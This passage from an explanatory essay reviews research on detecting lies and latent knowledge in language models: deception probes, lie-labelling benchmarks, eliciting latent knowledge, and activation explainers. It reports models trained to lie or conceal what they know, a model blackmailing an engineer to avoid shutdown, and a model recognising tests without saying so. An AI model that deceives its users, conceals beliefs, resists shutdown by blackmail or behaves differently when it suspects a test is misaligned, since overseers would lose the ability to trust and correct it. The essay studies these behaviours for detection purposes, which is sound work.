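The deception probe had barely above-chance balanced accuracy on trained lies, but it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply 75% of the time. Its scores therefore carried some information, and much of the failure came from the threshold. This doesn't help developers much in practice, because they have to choose a threshold before they have examples of the lies they are looking for.

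The detectors also failed for different reasons. When the researchers merely instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide its assumption about the user's gender, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its later failure. The older probe performed at chance even on the instructed model, so it apparently does not detect this kind of lie, whether prompted or trained.

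The fourth detector was another language model that read the subject's written reasoning. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning clearly revealed the contrary belief, which gave this detector a large advantage. Even on prompted lies, the best single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models tested, reached only 0.91. The researchers concluded from these results that high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs are still far off.

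### Who decides which replies are lies?

All these error rates depend on labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers can't confidently label a reply as strategic deception, an attempt to achieve something by causing a false belief, unless they already know what the model believes and wants. Suppose developers train a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The model may be trying to mislead them, or it may have acquired a reflex, like an opossum's reflex to play dead.

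Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. One prompt in the MASK test casts the model as a guard at a secret facility and has the President ask whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a dramatic scene in which the guard gives his word that all is well. When researchers asked the model who would be likely to write prompts like those in the test, it often named an AI safety researcher. The model seems to have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive the President.

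A prompt can also change what a model believes, or at least what it consistently maintains. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it drop a false claim. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have sincerely claimed to be Qwen, although a researcher who knew only that it normally gives its real name would have labelled the claim a lie.

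Cooney's team describe the problem as circular. To show that a test model is lying, researchers must first detect its contrary belief, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method already exposes in some setting. This excludes the lies that developers worry about most, those that leave no trace in a model's reasoning or other behaviour.

Some labelling errors are more ordinary. One part of Liars' Bench uses questions about dangerous science. If a model answers correctly under harmless wording but incorrectly when told that the answer could cause harm, the benchmark counts the second answer as a lie. Cooney's team had another model check the answers marked as correct for Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with 13% of them in the honest samples and 34% in the samples labelled as lies, so some of the supposed lies may have been right answers.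 In an earlier version of this test, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan, which makes it doubtful that those answers were attempts to deceive.

Labelling lies from a model's written reasoning avoids some of this uncertainty, but a detector tested only on such lies might respond to explicit talk of deception and miss a model that deceives without writing about it. Agents offer better evidence because their actions can contradict what they say. If an agent tells its user that a file is empty and then copies data out of it, researchers have reason to think it knew the file wasn't empty. A model that only produces text can also contradict itself, but it may be unclear which statement expresses its belief.

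The labelling problem is most serious for claims about how often a detector catches strategic deception. It matters less for comparisons between detectors on the same examples, though the advantage of the detector that read the models' reasoning shows that labels can distort these comparisons too.

### Does a useful detector need to find beliefs?

A developer might reply that a detector only needs to predict harm, whatever the model believes. For many purposes, the labels can leave beliefs out. Developers can check whether a coding agent reported that a program passed tests it had failed, or whether a model gave false information about a drug. Smith and colleagues consider this approach potentially more fruitful, although they say it would not strictly be deception detection. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) evaluates detectors on truthful and untruthful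 replies from censored models. Asking the same model to classify its own reply was a strong baseline, and probes were an effective alternative that required little compute.

A moderately accurate detector is often enough for deciding which replies to inspect. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's replies is a harmful falsehood, and a detector catches 73.2% of these while flagging 1% of the rest. In a million replies, it would flag 732 harmful falsehoods and 9,990 other replies. About 7% of the flagged replies would be harmful falsehoods, nearly 70 times the rate among all replies. This would save reviewers a great deal of work, whether or not the model itself uses the feature that the detector relies on.

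The same figures would be a poor basis for accusing a model of dishonesty, because about 93% of the accusations would be false. Greater accuracy would not solve the whole problem, because even a detector that perfectly predicted false statements about drugs would not distinguish a model that lied about a side effect from one that had never learned about it.

The practical reply is also weaker in new settings, where developers have no record of harm to check the detector against. The results on trained lies suggest that a feature that accompanied deception in the old settings may not accompany it in the new ones. Deceptive replies may not even share an internal cause. Similarly, a chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's line of attack, without any feature that represents them, because it may find each one through a separate search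 of possible moves.

Here it does matter whether the model uses the feature. If a model relies on a truth feature to work out what to conceal, further training can't easily remove the feature without making the model worse at concealment. If the model doesn't use the feature, training could weaken it or break its correlation with deception without changing how the model deceives people.

How to correct a false answer also depends on why the model gave it. If the model knows that a drug is dangerous and conceals it, training that rewards candour might help. If it is confabulating, it needs better information or practice in admitting uncertainty. A developer who assumes that a confabulating model is lying may reward it for claiming to have hidden knowledge it never had.

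## Does latent knowledge have to be used by the model?

Researchers who study latent knowledge try to recover correct answers that a model doesn't give. Whether the model has to use the information for it to count as knowledge depends on what they hope to learn.

### The vault and its predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system's core is a predictor, which takes a camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

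A video of a safe diamond may also mean that a thief has put a fake screen in front of the camera. People watching the video can't tell the difference. But the predictor must have taken the screen into account somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show.

Developers could therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words, and train it on cases simple enough for people to check. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator bases its answers on the predictor's internal representation of what is happening, while a human simulator gives the answers a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes,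 the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters. A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a translator might only have to look things up. But the more the predictor's way of describing the world differs from ours, the more complicated the translation becomes, until the simulator is simpler. A truth probe, such as the one Burns and colleagues trained without labels, is a very simple reporter, and the same worry applies to it.

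### Must the predictor use what it knows?

Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally. They list signs that together would strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. One is that the model's computation contains a feature that reliably correlates with the fact in question, and that this correlation is "causally responsible" for the model's lower loss. Another is that the same feature helps the model on the particular input. A feature that the rest of the model doesn't use meets neither condition. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the announcement of a talk by Christiano, Gerlach likewise describes latent knowledge as "instrumentally useful for achieving a low loss".

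So they mean information that the model uses, not everything that someone could extract from it. However, they say that their conditions are not necessary for knowledge. They chose cases in which nobody would seriously doubt that the model knew, and they leave open whether it knows in other cases.

Their standard is also looser than it first appears, because the model may use the information needed to work out an answer without ever using the answer itself. One of their examples is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain what they see in terms of moving objects. The predictor tracks every cell but does not represent objects. To answer whether a certain object is at a certain place, the translator searches the predictor's forecasts for the matching pattern of cells, so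 only the translator identifies the object.

This makes latent knowledge easier to have than the kind of belief needed for lying. A predictor that tracked every atom in the vault would have all the information needed to infer that the diamond was gone, but might never have made that inference.

### Learning facts and explaining conduct

The vault's owner wants to know whether the diamond is there. For that purpose, a feature the predictor doesn't use is as good as one it does use, if both are equally accurate. Christiano and colleagues suggest that, in practice, developers could train many different reporters and reject any plan if even one reports tampering. That precaution doesn't depend on whether the predictor uses what a reporter has found.

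A model's use of a feature can still be a reason to expect the feature to be accurate. When a predictor relies on a feature that is wrong, its predictions get worse, and training tends to correct the feature. Training doesn't correct an unused feature in this way, so it may be wrong in cases people can't check even if it is right in every case they can. (An unused copy of a used feature would be as reliable as the original.) But the same reasoning limits what we should expect a predictor to know. If the fake screen hides the diamond completely and permanently, nothing in the video depends on whether the thief then takes it. Training would therefore push the predictor to track the screen but do little to make it track the theft.

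Someone who wants to explain or predict a model's behavior has much more reason to care whether the model uses a feature. Suppose a probe shows that a medical model's activations distinguish dangerous drug combinations from safe ones. If no part of the model uses that feature, it won't keep the model from prescribing a dangerous combination, although a hospital using the model could still connect the probe to an alarm.

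### Models that answer as Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a small version of the problem by fine-tuning eight language models on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For example, when the prompt mentions Bob, the models should accept a sum whose first digit is one too high.

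The researchers trained probes on prompts about Alice and tested them on prompts about Bob. They measured success as

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, its AUROC was 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. These models are small by current standards, but the experiment showed that a probe can recover correct answers that a model has learned not to give.

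The question sets differ in whether knowing the truth would help a model answer as Bob. To apply Bob's rule about sums, a model would naturally work out the correct sum first. But Bob says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero, so a model doesn't need the city's true hemisphere to answer as him. The best method recovered 92% of the gap for addition and 91% for hemispheres, so the truth was about as easy to decode where the models didn't need it as where they probably did. Since the models presumably use the truth when they answer as Alice, the features are more likely to be dormant in Bob's prompts than unread.

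Mallen and colleagues also intervened on the probes' directions. If μ is the average activation and w a direction of length 1, they replaced each activation h with its mirror image:

h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w

If the average position along w were 4, an activation at 5 would move to 3. They then checked how well the model's answers still matched Bob's. As Marks and Tegmark had found, directions from the average false activation to the average true one affected the output far more than those from logistic regression, the standard way of training a linear probe. Yet the logistic regression probes had recovered slightly more of the gap, 81% against 76%. The effects were also fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes generalized best from Alice's prompts to Bob's. The features that best reveal the truth in Bob's prompts may therefore have little to do with how the model answers them, although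 changing one direction in one layer could easily miss copies of the same information elsewhere.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training models to use the information they conceal. One of these models, like a model from Cooney's study, acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it. The most effective way to reveal the concealed information was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. This method can only work if some part of the model uses the information, so its success is evidence of that use, whereas a probe's success is not.

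### Facts that models never state

A model can also fail to give a correct answer without any training to conceal it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. Two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so ranking five of them correctly gives a score of 0.83. External methods use only the model's word probabilities, including the probability that it says "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, while internal methods can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher score than every external one.

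"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who a well-known person married. A linear probe beat external methods, which rely on the model's outputs, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

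As with Vicidomini's probe, part of the gap may be because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the model also did worse than the probe when it judged answers it was given. But the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, so it may have combined associations that the model doesn't combine.

Gekhman and colleagues' definition doesn't require the model to use the information, and they mention the possibility that it is "stored but not used". This suits one of their aims, which is to get better answers. Using the probe to choose among the model's attempts gave a relative improvement of 12% over its usual answers. But their claim that a model can "internally know an answer perfectly" goes beyond what the ranking establishes, since a library catalogue could also rank the right author first.

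Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, studied information from the prompt rather than from training. Their probes recover whole propositions. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes first identify the concepts in the activations of individual tokens. They then match each person to a job by comparing activations along a particular set of directions, where "Greg" resembles "nurse" more than "physicist". Probes trained on simple English templates also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

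The propositions stayed faithful to the text when the models' answers did not in three situations: malicious instructions hidden in the prompt, behaviour implanted through training, and gender bias. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often encode a faithful picture of the world but "decode it unfaithfully", which suggests that the model uses the picture and then distorts it. The disagreement between propositions and answers fits that account, but it also fits one in which the model doesn't use the picture when answering. A biased model might retrieve Greg's job and then override it with a stereotype, or it might go straight from the name to the stereotype. Researchers could test which happens by swapping the recorded jobs and checking whether the biased answers change.

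### Did Claude believe that it was being tested?

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no prior decision about what to look for. It uses two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first turns an activation h into a short text z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training makes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

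‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 and report cases in which the model "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. In a blackmail test like the one Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model chose not to blackmail the engineer who was about to shut it down, and its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test. But one text produced from its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

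These texts often contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for corroboration. They converted 50 activations from each transcript into text and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 texts referred to an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. It rose when they added a direction associated with testing to the activations and fell when they subtracted it.

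This is good evidence that the activations contain information about whether the text looks like a test, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. The researchers counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, though it only refers to a well-known set of coding problems. A teacher can recognise an exam question without thinking that she is sitting an exam. The result with the added direction is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers derived that direction from a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing. Adding it should make the texts mention testing whatever the model concludes.

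The method isn't designed to separate information the model uses from information it doesn't. Training rewards a text for helping to rebuild the activation, but Braun's team found that the direction along which activations vary most can have almost no effect on a model's output. The copy that writes the texts is also a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it might infer things the activation doesn't contain. In a separate audit of a model with a hidden objective, the text-writing model had started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the objective. The source of the information may not matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the objective, but it is crucial to a claim about what the model believed at a given moment.

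Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model's true beliefs are unobservable and that the rates they report are not calibrated measures of its confidence. Their strongest evidence that a model uses latent knowledge comes from an experiment in which they asked Claude for a random odd number, while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text produced from one activation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the original activation. Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model seems to have used the information about the reward to choose its answer. However, the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through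 Anthropic's public interface.

Similar evidence would support saying that a model "believed" it was being tested. Subtracting the testing direction reduced how often the model wrote about being tested in three evaluations, so some part of the model uses that direction in those evaluations. When the model doesn't mention testing, we would want evidence that the information affected what it did, such as whether it resorted to blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail more often after Gurnee's team removed representations of fakery. That comes closer, but the removal also made the model less likely to write about its suspicions. It would be safer to say that Opus 4.6 represented signs of a test without mentioning them.

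### Could unread information find a reader later?

Gekhman and colleagues warn that undisclosed knowledge could surface unexpectedly. For example, a model's activations might encode a poison recipe that it never gives to users. If a new prompt draws out the recipe, the information was already there, so developers shouldn't conclude that a model never uses a dangerous feature after trying only a few kinds of prompt.

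If the rest of the model really doesn't use the feature, the model can't give the recipe in its answers unless its weights change. Fine-tuning can make the model use the feature, but it can also teach a model facts it never had, so the unused feature adds to the danger only if it makes this training easier. Researchers could test that by erasing the information from one copy of the model, fine-tuning that copy and an unaltered one, and comparing how many examples each needs before it gives the recipe.

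When a model's weights are public, anyone who knows what to look for can train a probe to extract information, even if the model never uses it. That is a good reason to worry about unused information, but it doesn't make the information a belief. A chemist doesn't know a recipe just because it is in an unopened book on her shelf, even though a burglar could steal the book.

### Two standards of honesty

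Christiano and colleagues set aside the problem of defining honesty. Honesty could mean that a model reports what it believes or, by a stricter standard, that it reports all the relevant information it holds.

We normally consider people honest if they say what they believe. A witness who says a car was blue because she believes it was blue is honest, even if a brain scan could reveal that her eyes had registered green. By this standard, a model that gives a wrong answer is mistaken rather than dishonest, even if it contains a feature that encodes the truth but that the rest of the model doesn't use.

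To train a model to meet this standard, developers need a measure of its beliefs that doesn't depend on its answers. If they reward agreement between the answers and a probe, training may change the feature the probe reads instead of the answers. Even with a perfect measure, the model could meet the standard by coming to believe its own false answers. Christiano and colleagues' version of the problem partly guards against this by requiring the model to predict about as well as the original, which makes it hard for the model to become honest by losing information its predictions depend on.

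A standard that requires a model to report all the information it contains needs a limit, since mutual information would include even the contents of an encrypted message. Limiting the standard to what a linear probe can decode would make a model's honesty depend on which tools researchers prefer. The information may also conflict. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on Bob's answers kept tracking them in Alice's prompts, where the models answered correctly. A model that reported everything would have to report both Bob's answer and the correct one, and say which was which.

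Training a model to meet this standard would mean teaching it to use every relevant feature that it doesn't already use. Learning to report a feature involves learning to use it, so the training would change what the model knows as well as what it discloses. That might be welcome, since the model would give more correct answers, but it is closer to teaching than to correcting dishonesty.

Christiano and colleagues require that, on questions people already understand, their model not give an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. This requires less than reporting everything a probe could find, but it can require more than reporting beliefs, since the predictor in the Game of Life has to answer questions about objects it has no concept of. The vault's owner would certainly also want to hear about a theft that can be detected only from a feature the predictor doesn't use. But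 if the reporter missed it, she would have a reason to build a better reporter but not yet a reason to suspect the predictor of hiding anything.
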